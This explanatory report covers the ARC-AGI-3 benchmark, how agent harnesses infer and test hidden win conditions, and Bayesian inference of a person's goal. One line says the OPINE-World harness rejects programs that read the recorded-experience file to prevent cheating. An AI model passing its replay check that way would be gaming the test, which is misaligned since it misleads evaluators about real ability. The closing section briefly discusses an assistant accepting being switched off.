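The ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026 to test how well agents explore, model, plan and work out what counts as success. Its 135 games take place on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours. A player can use up to five keys, click any cell and sometimes undo an action. Each game is a series of levels, and a level ends when the player meets an unstated condition. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so players can't tell the objective just by looking at the screen.

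The benchmark's score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes it in a actions, the level scores

S = min((h / a)², 1.15).

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline is the upper-median result among those who finished the level, for example the third best of five. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The formula in the foundation's paper caps the ratio of baseline actions to agent actions before squaring it, but the official scorecards cap it after squaring.

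An unfinished level scores 0. The first level has weight 1, the second has weight 2 and so on. A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, capped at the finished levels' share of the total weight. In a game with five levels, an agent that completes the first three at human speed and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. The overall score is the average across games.

An agent can simulate any number of routes without penalty because only actions in the game count toward its score. But each wrong guess about the objective that it tests in the game is likely to lower that score.

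At launch, people could solve every game, while the best AI models scored below 1% on the private ones. Models have since improved a great deal. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) report in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* that GPT-6 Astra completed 12 of the 25 public games in the standard test setup and all 25 in a setup that preserved more of its reasoning. The public games are easier than the private ones, and the results below come from public games unless stated otherwise.

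### From a guess to a plan

OPINE-World is a harness, a program that controls what a language model sees, remembers and can do. It describes each game in plain-language notes and in a Python program. A third component keeps statistics on how each type of object responds to each action, and directs exploration towards effects that the agent has tested too little or cannot yet explain. OPINE-World raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 1.5% to 78.4%, and GPT-5.5's from 0.5% to 84.3%.

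Its treatment of goals is easiest to follow in the game ft09. Each level has coloured answer cells next to patterned squares. Clicking an answer cell changes it to the next colour in a fixed order, and in later levels it can change neighbouring cells too. The pattern on a square shows the required colour of each answer cell around it. The level ends when every answer cell has its required colour. The agent starts without knowing any of this and can click in 4,096 places.

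The agent first writes candidate goals in its notes. For ft09, it eventually writes that success requires every answer cell to be right at once, and it records as an open question whether grey is a neutral colour on levels with three colours. Notes can hold vague ideas and rival explanations together, unlike a program that must return one prediction.

Next, a language model turns a candidate into a predicate, a function that returns 1 for true and 0 for false. The predicate refers to objects that the program has identified in the image. For ft09 it is

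Ĝ = 1 if colour(c) = required colour(c) for every answer cell c, and 0 otherwise.

The predicate then becomes a reward function:

R̂(s, a, s′) = r⁰ + (r⁺ − r⁰) Ĝ(s, a, s′).

Here s is the state before action a, s′ is the state after it, r⁰ is the reward for an ordinary step and r⁺ is the reward for success. In ft09, r⁰ is 0 and r⁺ is 1, so the predicted reward equals the predicate. A board with one wrong cell gets the same reward as a board with five, so the planner has to search ahead for a fully correct board.

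The harness then runs the program over every recorded step and accepts it only if it reproduces each observed state and reward. The program's goal predicate must therefore be true at every past success and false at every other step. To prevent cheating, the harness rejects any program that refers to the file of recorded experience. Sergey Rodionov's *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) and Tycho also check Python models against past observations. Rodionov lists "better hypothesis management" among the most important next steps.

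A program can pass the replay check even if its goal is bad. After a single success, a predicate that is true only for that exact winning board fits the record but is useless on the next level. OPINE-World therefore has a separate language-model critic that periodically checks for rules tied to one layout.

Finally, the planner searches the simulated futures for a sequence of actions with a predicted reward above zero. The agent carries out a short part of the plan, compares each result with the prediction and stops if they differ. The planner is available only after the agent completes a level. Before that, candidate goals can influence what the language model explores, but the harness does not plan towards them.

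### What a failed plan shows

A plan aimed at a predicted success produces evidence even if it fails. If the game departs from the predictions along the way, the transition model is wrong and the goal hypothesis remains untested. If every predicted state appears and the level still doesn't end, the goal hypothesis is wrong. *OPINE-World* calls this "goal-directed falsification". Random exploration can also expose errors, but a plan tests the parts of the model that the agent relies on to win.

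In the game sp80, the agent predicted that a plan would fill all three cups. They filled, but the reward was 0. The agent wrote in its log that filling every cup was not the win condition. It also noted that it had about 84 moves left, so it had not failed by running out of moves. This matters because a failed test counts against a goal only if nothing else explains the failure.

*Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning before the agent has completed any level. Its harness also keeps a Python model of the game. When the model reproduces the whole record but contains no reachable goal, the harness searches the simulated states for signs of progress, such as a colour disappearing or a new one appearing. A language model then writes a predicate describing the most promising change.

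Two checks require no actions. The predicate must be false for every recorded image, because the game continued after each of them. The harness also discards any candidate state that the agent has already reached without success. If a candidate passes, the agent follows the shortest simulated route to it and adopts the goal if the level ends. If the agent reaches the predicted state but the level continues, the harness permanently excludes that candidate. If a prediction fails on the way, the agent repairs the transition model and keeps the candidate for another attempt.

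Twin completed 179 of the 183 public levels, and its first goal hypothesis was right on 156 of those 179 (87%). This rate makes guessing an objective from scratch look easier than it is, because the program carries over from one level to the next and only 25 levels are the first in their game. At least 131 of the 156 correct guesses therefore came after the agent had completed a level of the same game.

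Skoutnev and colleagues conclude that inferring the goal was harder than modelling the game. On sp80, for instance, the model predicted 92.3% of outcomes correctly, but working out the goal of the sixth level delayed the agent. Twin scored 93.3% overall, higher than OPINE-World, but it used a different language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. No controlled experiment has compared guessing a goal early with waiting for a first success.

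### Two goals that fit the same success

Suppose the corridor is the first level of such a game. The agent knows the transition table but not the objective, and considers three goal hypotheses: "hold the key", "reach the door with the key" and "visit both ends". It takes two steps left and picks up the key. The level does not end, which refutes "hold the key". The agent then walks to the door, and the level ends on the sixth step. Both remaining hypotheses fit, because the agent has visited both ends and reached the door with the key.

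In the second level, the designers move the key to cell 1. The agent can now collect it with one step left and then reach the door with three steps right. To visit both ends, it must take two steps left and then four right.

| Goal hypothesis | Level 1, key picked up at step 2 and level continues | Level 1, door reached at step 6 and level ends | Level 2, earliest predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
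| Hold the key | refuted | | |
| Reach the door with the key | fits | fits | after 4 actions |
| Visit both ends | fits | fits | after 6 actions |

In a game without chance, each hypothesis is either consistent with what happened or ruled out by it. *Memento 3* states that observations therefore remove the contradicted models of a game and leave the relative odds of the rest unchanged. The same holds for hypotheses about the goal. If the agent starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three hypotheses, picking up the key changes them to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Reaching the door then wins the level but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because both remaining hypotheses predicted success at that moment, so the agent still does not know which of the two goals is right.

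The agent can settle the question in one run of the second level, but only if it takes the four-step route. If the level ends at the door, "visit both ends" is wrong. If the level continues, "reach the door with the key" is wrong, and the agent needs four more steps to reach cell 0. On the six-step route, the agent has the key and has visited both ends when it reaches the door, so the level would end at the same step under either hypothesis.

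The shorter route also has the better expected score. Suppose the human baseline is the shortest solution, which takes four actions if the goal is the door and six if it is visiting both ends. The four-step route then scores 1 if the goal is the door and (6/8)² = 0.5625 if it is visiting both ends. The six-step route scores (4/6)² = 0.444 for the door and 1 for both ends. With a probability of 0.6 for the door and 0.4 for both ends, the expected scores are 0.825 for the four-step route and 0.667 for the six-step route.

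*Explore Before You Solve* (2026) also treats the hidden win condition as a belief that the agent updates after every step. It argues that an agent that commits immediately to its most likely guess will, on average, waste actions in proportion to its uncertainty. The corridor is an exception because the agent's most likely guess, "hold the key", was wrong, but testing it wasted no actions, since both other goals also required a trip to cell 0, where the key was. The number of actions wasted on a wrong guess therefore also depends on whether the agent can test it on the way to the other possible goals.

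The goal "visit both ends" depends on where the agent has already been, as does the patrol's goal of visiting every room. OPINE-World can include this history in its description of a state. Twin's goal function receives only the current image, so it could express this goal only if the image showed which ends the agent had visited or if the program kept its own record.

### Success with the wrong explanation

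Language models have carried mistaken theories from one level to the next. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study of older models, describes a run of the game ka59 in which Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character, which happened to work on that layout. On the second level, which required matching and pushing shapes, the theory became that it should click each target to fill it, and the run never recovered.

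Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, found a similar case in LS20, where the player can enter the goal only if a "key" figure on the screen matches it. Stepping on a plus sign turns the key. In one run the model, a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, stepped on the plus and concluded that it had collected the sign, when it had actually turned the key to the right position. The model then walked to the goal and got in. It would have got in under either explanation, and it corrected its mistake only later.

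People more often went back to investigate. In nine of 18 human recordings, the player turned the key again before entering the goal. Doing so could undo a match, but it let the player see again what the plus did. Aioanei and colleagues point out that a player might return for other reasons.

They also examined 50 runs in which the model got stuck on a level. The model's stated rules covered what actions do as well as how to win. It fully tested its rule before relying on it in 11 runs, partly tested it in 25 and did not test it in 14. In 32 runs it carried on despite evidence against the rule. These counts are unreliable, because when other readers rechecked 32 of the 50 runs, they found a test in 21 of them, while the original reading had found a test in only 8.

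An agent can also check too much. When Aioanei and colleagues trained the model to check its rules, the share of rule-defining replies that included a check against the record rose from 18% to 82%, but the number of levels completed on 30 new games fell from 141 to 55. The checks may not have caused the decline, because the trained model's typical reply was also more than three times as long, under the same time limit. Every training example contained a check, so the model had no examples of when to skip one. In the corridor, a check is worth making when the two goals predict different results, and taking the six-step route would be a wasted check.

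### What happens to a refuted goal

After refuting the candidate goal "hold the key", the agent can delete it, edit it, or keep it on record but suppress it. If the agent deletes the goal, it may soon propose the same one again, because the key still looks important. Editing keeps the useful part, for example by turning "hold the key" into "hold the key and stand at the door". An agent that discarded every idea involving the key would never find the right goal.

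If the agent instead suppresses the hypothesis and keeps the evidence against it, it can avoid repeating the test. It can also revive the hypothesis if the evidence turns out to be faulty, for example because the agent misread the screen and never picked up the key.

OPINE-World edits the predicate in its program and keeps rejected explanations in its notes. One note is about a mechanism rather than a goal: a gate in the game g50t. The agent had thought that the gate stayed in its new position after a single press of a plate. Two early levels were also consistent with each press reversing the gate, because the agent had never pressed twice in the relevant way. A double press on a later level showed that the first explanation was wrong, and the note records the new rule and the observation that forced the change.

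The replay check keeps refuted goals out of the program. Any predicate that predicts success when the agent picks up the key conflicts with the recorded reward of 0, so the harness will reject it. But the language model also uses the notes to choose actions directly, and no comparable check applies to those choices.

A run of the game cn04, in which the harness lacked its statistical component, shows that an agent can act on an idea it has already recorded as false. At step 928, the agent wrote that it had falsified a particular way of joining the shapes, since it had built the exact arrangement and received no reward. By step 972 it had returned to the same construction, even though it still had the idea on record as false.

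Language models may be prone to proposing a goal again after it has been rejected. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies agents based on small language models that repeat a tool call right after seeing it fail. It cites earlier findings that naming something in a prompt makes a model more likely to produce it, even if the prompt forbids it. A note that "all cups filled" is not the goal might therefore make the model more likely to propose that goal again. The paper mentions clearing the context before trying again as one remedy, but this also removes the reason for the rejection.

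Twin uses ordinary code in the harness to suppress refuted candidates, so the language model cannot return to them. This is safer if the image shows everything relevant about the state. If a level has a hidden timer, though, the same image could indicate failure at one moment and success later, and a permanent ban would rule out the right answer.

### Removing the notes

*OPINE-World* tested whether the notes help by comparing three versions of the system on five games, with one run per game for each version. All three used Claude Opus 4.8 at a low reasoning setting. The first kept the notes, the second had no lasting notes and no explanatory comments in its code, and the third had no separate notes but could keep comments in its code.

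| Version | Mean RHAE | Mean levels completed per game |
|---|---|---|
| Notes kept | 55.8% | 4.4 |
| Comments in the code only | 37.7% | 3.4 |
| Neither notes nor comments | 17.2% | 2.4 |

The averages hide large differences between games. On cd82, the score fell from 91.1% to 7.9% without notes or comments, while on g50t it was 24.6% with or without them. On ft09, the version with only comments scored highest, at 100% compared with 90.1% for the full system. Five games with a single run each are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

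The experiment also removed all the notes, including those on objects, mechanisms and open questions, so it can't show how much the record of candidate goals contributed. Notes do seem to help with mechanisms. In a separate test on g50t, the researchers gave both versions the same recorded actions and disabled the planner. Programs written with notes predicted 83.9% of new transitions exactly, compared with 66.9% for programs written without them. That measure did not involve the goal. Isolating the value of goal notes would require deleting only those notes.

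### People and models thinking aloud

For an October 2026 study, Liu and colleagues recorded people talking while they played the public games. The data cover 144 completed games by 64 paid participants. A reminder appeared on the screen whenever a player was silent for about ten seconds. The researchers also collected 250 published runs by language models, 100 without a specialised harness and 150 with one, along with any reasoning the developers had released.

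When people did not know the objective of a level, they named at least one candidate goal on 36 of 57 occasions (63%), and models did so on 79 of 83 (95%). In one run of the game AR25, for instance, a model wrote in its notes that the goal was unknown and considered aligning a shape with a target or fitting it into a template. The 83 occasions come from 119 successful runs with three harnesses, one of them OPINE-World, so they are weak evidence about models working without such help.

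Part of the difference probably comes from how the players express themselves. The models produce written reasoning, code and notes, and OPINE-World's notes have a place for candidate goals. A person who is busy playing may have two possibilities in mind and say only "I don't know what I'm supposed to do". The researchers would then record an unknown goal with no candidates. Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation for finding 593 mistaken conclusions about game mechanisms in the models' records and only 15 in people's speech.

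Some of the difference may still be real. When people acted to gather information, they explored without a particular hypothesis 40.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for the models. Both groups tested a hypothesis about 49% of the time. But these figures depend on the same spoken and written records, so they have the same weakness. The human data also exclude everyone who gave up or ran out of time. A fairer comparison would stop people and models at the same point in a level and ask each to list the goals they were considering.

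## Planners that model actions and transitions but not the goal

An agent can also play these games without proposing any goal. It records what its actions do, keeps trying new ones, and relies on the game to end the level if it wins. In a 2025 competition, two of the three entries that completed the most levels worked this way. Most later systems also try to represent success. Comparing the two approaches gives some evidence, though not very clean, about what a goal adds to a transition model.

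### Exploring until the level ends

The competition used a preview of ARC-AGI-3 with six games, three of which the entrants could not see. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an entry that maps each level as it plays. The program divides the screen into single-coloured patches and masks anything that looks like a status bar, so that a falling step counter does not make every screen look new. The rest of the image identifies the state. For each state, the map records which actions the agent has tried and where each one led.

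If the current state has an untried action, the agent tries it. If not, it takes the shortest known route to a state that has one. In games with clicking, it first clicks the patches that look most like buttons and moves on to less likely ones only when it has run out of those.

The map does not mark any state as a win. The planner has a goal test of a sort, since it searches for a state with an untried action. But this test checks the agent's own records and is the same in every game, so it contains no information about how to win.

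This method works well in the corridor, which has only 16 combinations of state and action. The agent reaches the door in six to 20 actions, depending on luck. In the slowest runs, it goes back to try walking into the closed door and later tests a backward step from nearly every cell. If the baseline is six actions, a run of 20 scores (6/20)² = 9%.

StochasticGoose, the winning entry, stored even less. According to Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3*, its neural network predicts only whether an action will change the screen, and the agent favours actions that probably will. The network does not predict the new screen itself, so it is only a partial transition model and cannot be used to plan a route. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a game in which the agent made nearly 350 useless clicks before learning which parts of the screen responded.

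The next table compares these two entries with two others on the hidden games. Blind Squirrel also mapped states, but after each success it trained a network to estimate how close a state was to progress. Fluxonian used a language model that wrote code.

| Entry | How it chose actions | Levels completed | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | predicted which actions change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
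| Blind Squirrel | map of states and a learned value | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Graph explorer | map of states and untried actions | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | language model and code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

The graph explorer completed more than twice as many levels as Fluxonian but scored less than half as much, because the score compares how many actions an agent takes with how many people take. StochasticGoose used about 14,200 actions for each level it completed. A bug also held the graph explorer back. The explorer did not record actions that reset the game as already tried, so it sometimes repeated them in a loop. Rudakov and colleagues report a median of 30 out of 52 levels across all six games in their own longer runs.

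In those runs, exploration was enough when a game had few relevant states and the things worth clicking stood out. For example, the agent completed all nine levels of the game as66 every time, and the first three levels of vc33 took medians of 9, 7 and 36 actions. The method also needs the whole state to be visible and each action to have the same effect every time.

In LS20, the agent took a median of 124 actions to complete the first level and about 3,200 to complete the second. It never completed the third, although a run allowed up to 96,000 actions per game, because there were too many states to search. A simplified version of ft09 has the same problem. It has 20 answer cells and two colours, and each click changes the colour of one cell, so there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible boards, only one of which wins. The transition model is trivial, but an agent that explores without knowing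 the goal could have to try nearly all of the boards. An agent that also knows the required colour of each cell needs at most 20 clicks.

ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were "too friendly to random search" and emphasised action efficiency in the full benchmark. The human baselines for the first two levels of LS20 are now 22 and 123 actions. The graph explorer's medians would score about 3% and 0.15% against these baselines, although the designers have since changed the game slightly. Tufa Labs' 2026 prize entry runs a language model, and ARC Prize describes it as a "spiritual successor" to StochasticGoose.

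### Predicting motion and predicting success

Tycho's Python programs use one function to predict the next state and another, the outcome function, to recognise success or failure. Two more functions build the starting state from the first image and draw the predicted screen. *Tycho* explains that the harness checks the outcome function separately because "a model may reproduce motion while misidentifying the goal or a hazard".

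In the game sk48, a system of two language-model agents built a simulator of the game but did not work out the goal. The actor played the game, and the builder wrote the simulator but could not play. The builder repeatedly reported that its simulator, which modelled a gripper and some blocks, reproduced every observed move. But the system had not completed a level, so it had no example of success. The two agents took a small picture on the screen as a clue and proposed a series of goals, such as lining the colours up horizontally or stacking them vertically. Each arrangement could be reached in the simulator, and the actor carried out the long plans that resulted, but the system had still not completed a level after 314 actions and 13 calls to the builder.

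Conversely, a faulty world model can lead an agent to reject a correct goal. Aioanei and colleagues describe a run of CN04 in which the agent's tentative goal was to join all the pieces. It wrote a search for such an arrangement but left out the offset of one piece. The search found no solutions, so the agent rejected the goal. With the offset restored, the same search finds four solutions. A BDI agent makes the same mistake when it drops a goal that it wrongly believes to be impossible.

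### Four policies with the same language model

The first version of *Tycho*, from July 2026, compared four policies for using a world model on the 25 public games, all with Claude Opus 4.8. Under the first, the actor played directly, with the full record of the game but no simulator. Under the second, the actor wrote and edited the simulator itself. Under the third, which this report calls requested delegation, the actor could ask a builder to do so. Under the fourth, automatic repair, the harness called the builder whenever the simulator failed a check, at the start of new levels, and after fatal mistakes.

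| Policy | RHAE | Levels completed (of 183) | Transitions matched | Level completions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 79.07 | 157 | no simulator | no simulator |
| Single actor | 85.36 | 162 | 13.9% | 21.1% |
| Requested delegation | 88.49 | 166 | 16.2% | 20.0% |
| Automatic repair | 83.07 | 162 | 88.1% | 77.7% |

The last two columns show results from testing the simulator as it was before each action. Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate transitions but scored lower than the other two policies that used a simulator.

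It would be tidy if automatic repair had learned the motion and missed the goal, but the last column does not support that. Its simulators also recognised level completions much more often than the others. That column covers only levels that the agent went on to complete, however, so it leaves out cases like sk48, where an unknown goal may be what stopped the agent. (Automatic repair, as it happens, completed all eight levels of sk48.)

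Part of the explanation is that automatic repair called the builder 1,192 times, compared with 147 under requested delegation, and five of its seven unfinished games stopped at the limit on language-model calls. A working simulator was available before only 52% of its actions, compared with 83.5% under requested delegation. The actor also made little use of the planner, so even an accurate simulator could not help much. Only 5.9% of the actor's actions under automatic repair agreed with a plan that the harness had found, and less than 1% did under each of the other two policies.

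The measure of accuracy is also very strict. A prediction counts as a match only if every cell the simulator marks as known is correct, and a screen has 4,096 cells. By the end of the runs, the single actor's simulators predicted 90.2% of those cells correctly but matched only 22% of transitions. If a simulator gets the step counter wrong, it can fail to match any transition, yet a planner can still use it to find the way to the exit.

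*Tycho* defines a condition called route sufficiency. A model is sufficient for a plan if, after every step, its predicted screen is compatible with the real one, its predicted outcome is right and the next action is available. The plan then works even if the model is wrong elsewhere. The corridor's six-step plan uses six of the 16 entries in the transition table. If those six are right and the door is the goal, the plan works even if the other ten are wrong. A model with all 16 entries right but the wrong goal, "hold the key", produces a two-step plan that fails.

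In the seventh level of the game tu93, for instance, the single actor reduced the screen to a map of 9 by 13 rooms and left the remaining-moves bar undetermined. A search through 189 states found a 13-action plan that removed a hazard on the way, and the actor followed it to the end of the level.

### How much the comparison can show

Each policy had only one run on each game. The difference between requested delegation and automatic repair is 5.43 points, with a 95% interval from −6.73 to 16.44. The interval includes zero, so the order of these two policies could depend on which games are in the public set. The advantage of requested delegation over no model is better supported, at 9.42 points with an interval from 3.97 to 15.76. Both intervals come from resampling the games and do not account for chance variation within a run, which would add uncertainty.

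The comparison did not test a policy that modeled transitions but not the goal. All three policies with a simulator had an outcome function, and the policy without a simulator had neither an outcome function nor a transition function. An actor without a simulator could also write a goal in its notes.

A fault in the harness also affected the evidence about goals. After a winning action, the game returns several images, one of which shows the finished board. On about half of the completed levels, the harness stored the wrong image as the picture of success and showed it to the agent. The revised paper corrects the error and finds that the scores and the figures in the table above still accurately record what happened. But an agent that studied those images to work out the goal had misleading evidence, and nobody knows how it would have played with the correct images.

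Simulator accuracy and quality of play were only loosely connected in two further runs with requested delegation. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 100.00, but at the end of their runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's simulators matched 99.5% of transitions and Opus 5's matched 70.3%. Opus 5 also used fewer actions (6,641, compared with 7,766). A perfect score therefore does not require a nearly perfect simulator, but the two language models differ in too many other ways to conclude that a rough simulator is better.

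### Which parts of an executable model help

Sergey Rodionov's first study, *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, tested an agent that maintained a Python model that included a goal check. The agent replayed the model against past observations, repeatedly simplified it and used it to plan. Another program executed each plan one action at a time and stopped if the game departed from the prediction. With GPT-5.5, the agent scored 58.12% on the public games and completed 15 of the 25. With GPT-5.4, it scored 41.29% and completed eight. Because the study tested all these parts together, it could not show which of them mattered.

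*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares four versions of the agent. The simplest had to keep only a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a simulator and planning code. The third received regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules. The full version added a fixed program structure and tools that check the simulator against every recorded screen and outcome. All four could write and run code at any time, so the comparison tests the effect of requiring the agent to maintain a simulator, not the effect of giving it access to programming.

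The table gives each version's RHAE with two language models at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Language model and effort | Text only | With simulator | With simplification | With verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

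Requiring a simulator raised the score in one setting and lowered it in the other three, once by almost eight points. Rodionov suggests that maintaining the simulator took effort away from the game. Simplification helped in every setting except the weakest, where the agent may have been simplifying a model it did not yet understand. Verification scored highest in all four settings, but by as little as 0.62 points, and it used about two to three times as many weighted tokens as text alone.

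The choice of language model and effort often mattered more than any of this. The average over the four versions rose from 34.36 in the weakest setting to 72.52 in the strongest. Each cell of the table is a single run, and single runs can go badly wrong. In one run, which Rodionov discarded after a computer restarted, the verification agent took 1,008 actions on the first level of sk48, where the human baseline is 61. Rodionov attributes such failures to tunnel vision and does not say whether the goal was the obstacle in this case.

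The verification tools include two tests that concern goals. One checks whether the simulator predicts the recorded outcome of every past attempt. The other checks whether the planner can reach a simulated win on levels the agent has already completed. Both were added with the templates and the screen checks, so their separate contribution is unknown. Like Tycho's policies, all four versions had to work out the objective, and none had a transition model without an objective.

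In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the text-only version completed all 183 levels, so this language model no longer needed the simulator to complete the games. The text-only version scored 95.97 and used 10,111 actions, 41% fewer than the human baseline. The verification version also completed every level and scored 98.77, using 23% fewer actions than the text-only version but more than three times as many weighted tokens.

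### Winning without testing the rules

Completing levels is also weak evidence that an agent understands the goal. Aioanei and colleagues' small language model, which opened the goal in LS20 with a mistaken theory of the plus sign, also made errors there about the condition for winning. On the first level, one turn of the key makes it match the figure at the goal. Although the model had the right way to turn the key, in two of four plays it mistook the match for the end of the level and kept turning the key, five times in one play and nine in the other.

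On the third level, the key must also be the right colour. The model detected the new colour tile in all four plays, but in three of them it first went to the goal with a key of the wrong colour and lost a life. All seven people in the replayed recordings went to the colour tile before the tile that turns the key.

The model seldom checked its predictions in code. Across 100 plays it wrote 9,170 different programs. Of these, 145 predicted the next state, and only six of those compared the predictions with what had happened. The model could also have checked by looking back at the record or by trying something, so these counts do not measure all its testing.

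After training to check more often, the model completed far fewer levels, as the previous section described, and finished seven new games instead of 22. The training made rule-defining replies that compared the rule with the record far more common. But when something surprising happened, the share of replies that compared the result with the expectation and tried to separate the possible explanations rose only from 5% (4 of 75) to 7% (42 of 597).

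Checking a transition rule against the record is often informative, because every move supplies an example. Before the first win, though, the record contains no successes. The agent can use it to rule out a goal that it has already met without winning, but not to distinguish between goals that it has not yet met. To distinguish between those, the agent has to act, preferably in a way that the rival explanations predict differently. The experiment did not separately train the skill of choosing such actions, and the longer replies used up time, so it is unclear whether better-chosen checks would have helped.

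### Late-2026 models

The November 2026 revision of *Tycho* repeats the four-policy comparison with a newer harness and four current models, using three runs per combination. The average score was at least 98.68 in all 16 combinations, and the agents completed 1,196 of 1,200 games. Without a simulator, Opus 4.8 had scored 79.07, while the new models scored between 98.89 and 100.00. A simulator could add almost nothing to the new models' scores, so the revised study compares actions and costs.

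| Language model | RHAE without a simulator | RHAE with automatic repair | Change in actions with repair | Cost of a 25-game run, without and with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 99.03 | 100.00 | −4.5% | $26 and $164 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00 | 100.00 | −5.8% | $49 and $335 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.89 | 99.84 | −14.4% | $142 and $460 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.80 | 100.00 | −6.1% | $164 and $449 |

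The figures for actions compare the same games under both policies. None of the intervals for the four reductions includes zero change, but the paper makes 24 of these comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons.

The agents now plan with their simulators far more than Opus 4.8 did. Under automatic repair, 42% to 79% of their actions matched a plan from the harness. The two GPT models also built simulators when they had the choice, and used about 2% to 5% fewer actions than without one. The two Claude models rarely built one. They called the builder once in 12 runs where they could have written a simulator or asked for one, so for them those policies amounted to playing directly, although they did write some search code of their own.

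At least on these games, an explicit model therefore now does more to reduce the number of actions than to increase the number of levels completed. The public games are easier, and the developers used them to build the harness, but current models also complete games outside that set. *Tycho* cites ARC Prize's result of 100.0% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the semi-private games, in a setup that preserves the model's reasoning between requests but does not require a simulator.

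A language model that wins every level in about half the actions people need has very probably worked out what counts as winning. It may state the goal in its reasoning, write it in its notes or represent it only in its network's activity. These runs show that the agent no longer needs to keep the goal in a program that someone else can run.

### An experiment on the goal alone

Researchers would have to hold the transition model fixed to isolate what an explicit goal contributes. They could write a correct simulator for each game, give every agent the same one, and start each run from the same saved position. The agents would then differ only in the information they received about success.

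| Version | What the agent receives | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|---|
| No goal | the simulator and a rule for exploring | how far transitions alone can take the agent |
| Goal in words | the correct win condition as a sentence | the value of knowing the goal |
| Goal as a function | the same condition as code that the planner can run | the value of making the goal checkable |
| Wrong goal | a plausible but false condition as code | the cost of a mistake like the one in sk48 |
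| Inferred goal | only the game's own signals of success | how much of the difficulty lies in guessing |

The existing studies do not compare stating the goal in words with writing it as a function. Both versions would contain the same information, so any difference in results would come from its form. Researchers would have to stop the agent with the sentence from turning it into code, and that restriction might itself make the agent play worse. A version without a goal is harder to set up, because a language model will soon generate a goal of its own. A fixed program like the graph explorer would avoid this, but researchers would then need to use a fixed program with the goal function too, so that the two versions differed only in the goal.

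Experiments testing whether an explicit goal helps would also need many runs. Aioanei and colleagues restored four failed plays to a point before the failure and let the same model continue ten times from each, without any help. It completed the level in 19 of the 40 attempts, so a single successful rerun with an explicit goal would be very weak evidence that the goal helped. If the usual success rate is 48% and a goal function raises it to 68%, an experiment needs about 90 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In their setup, 20 continuations took 20 to 35 minutes on one graphics processor, so 180 runs would take about three to five hours.

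## Agents that are uncertain what a person wants

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, an agent can test its guess about the objective, because a level ends when the player meets it. An assistant helping a person seldom gets such a clear signal. It has to infer the goal from what the person does, but people plan badly, change their minds and sometimes try to switch the assistant off. Some researchers want to make use of the agent's uncertainty about the goal, because a robot that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason to let the owner stop it.

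### Inferring a goal from someone's actions

The standard method is Bayes' rule again, this time applied to another agent's goal g:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(actions | g) P(g).

The prior is now over goals instead of action sequences. The observer gets P(actions | g) by assuming that the person plans roughly well and working out what someone with goal g would probably do.

Suppose a person is in cell 2 of the corridor without the key. The observer assigns a probability of 0.8 to the goal "stand at the door" and 0.2 to "stand in cell 3", and assumes that people take the best step for their goal 90% of the time. The person steps right, away from the key, which would be a mistake for someone who wanted to reach the door, so the probability of that goal falls to 0.31. The person then steps back to the left, which returns the probability to 0.80, and a second step left raises it to 0.97.

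This observer treats the first step as a random slip, but the person probably walked up to the door, found it shut and only then thought of the key. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) presents an observer that allows for this. The observer assumes that people search a limited number of states, carry out the partial plan they have found, and plan again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. It keeps many hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that predicted what the person did. It extends a plan only when the person reaches its end, so it doesn't have to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

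One test used a maze with three gems and keys that each open one door. The observer could identify the right gem even when the player had wasted a key and could no longer reach that gem. In a pilot study, eight people judged the player's goal in ten recordings. Their judgments correlated at 0.89 with the new model's and at 0.51 with those of an older method that attributes errors to individual actions. In one recording, the older method still favoured the wrong gem after the player had turned back, because it assigns a fairly high probability to players undoing their own steps by mistake.

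The new model's advantage in accuracy was less clear. Three quarters of the way through a recording, it ranked the right gem first in 74% of cases. The older method did so in 80%, but only with advance access to the recorded routes, which an assistant would not have. Without that access, it did no better than chance. On routes taken by five real people, the new model was right 79% of the time.

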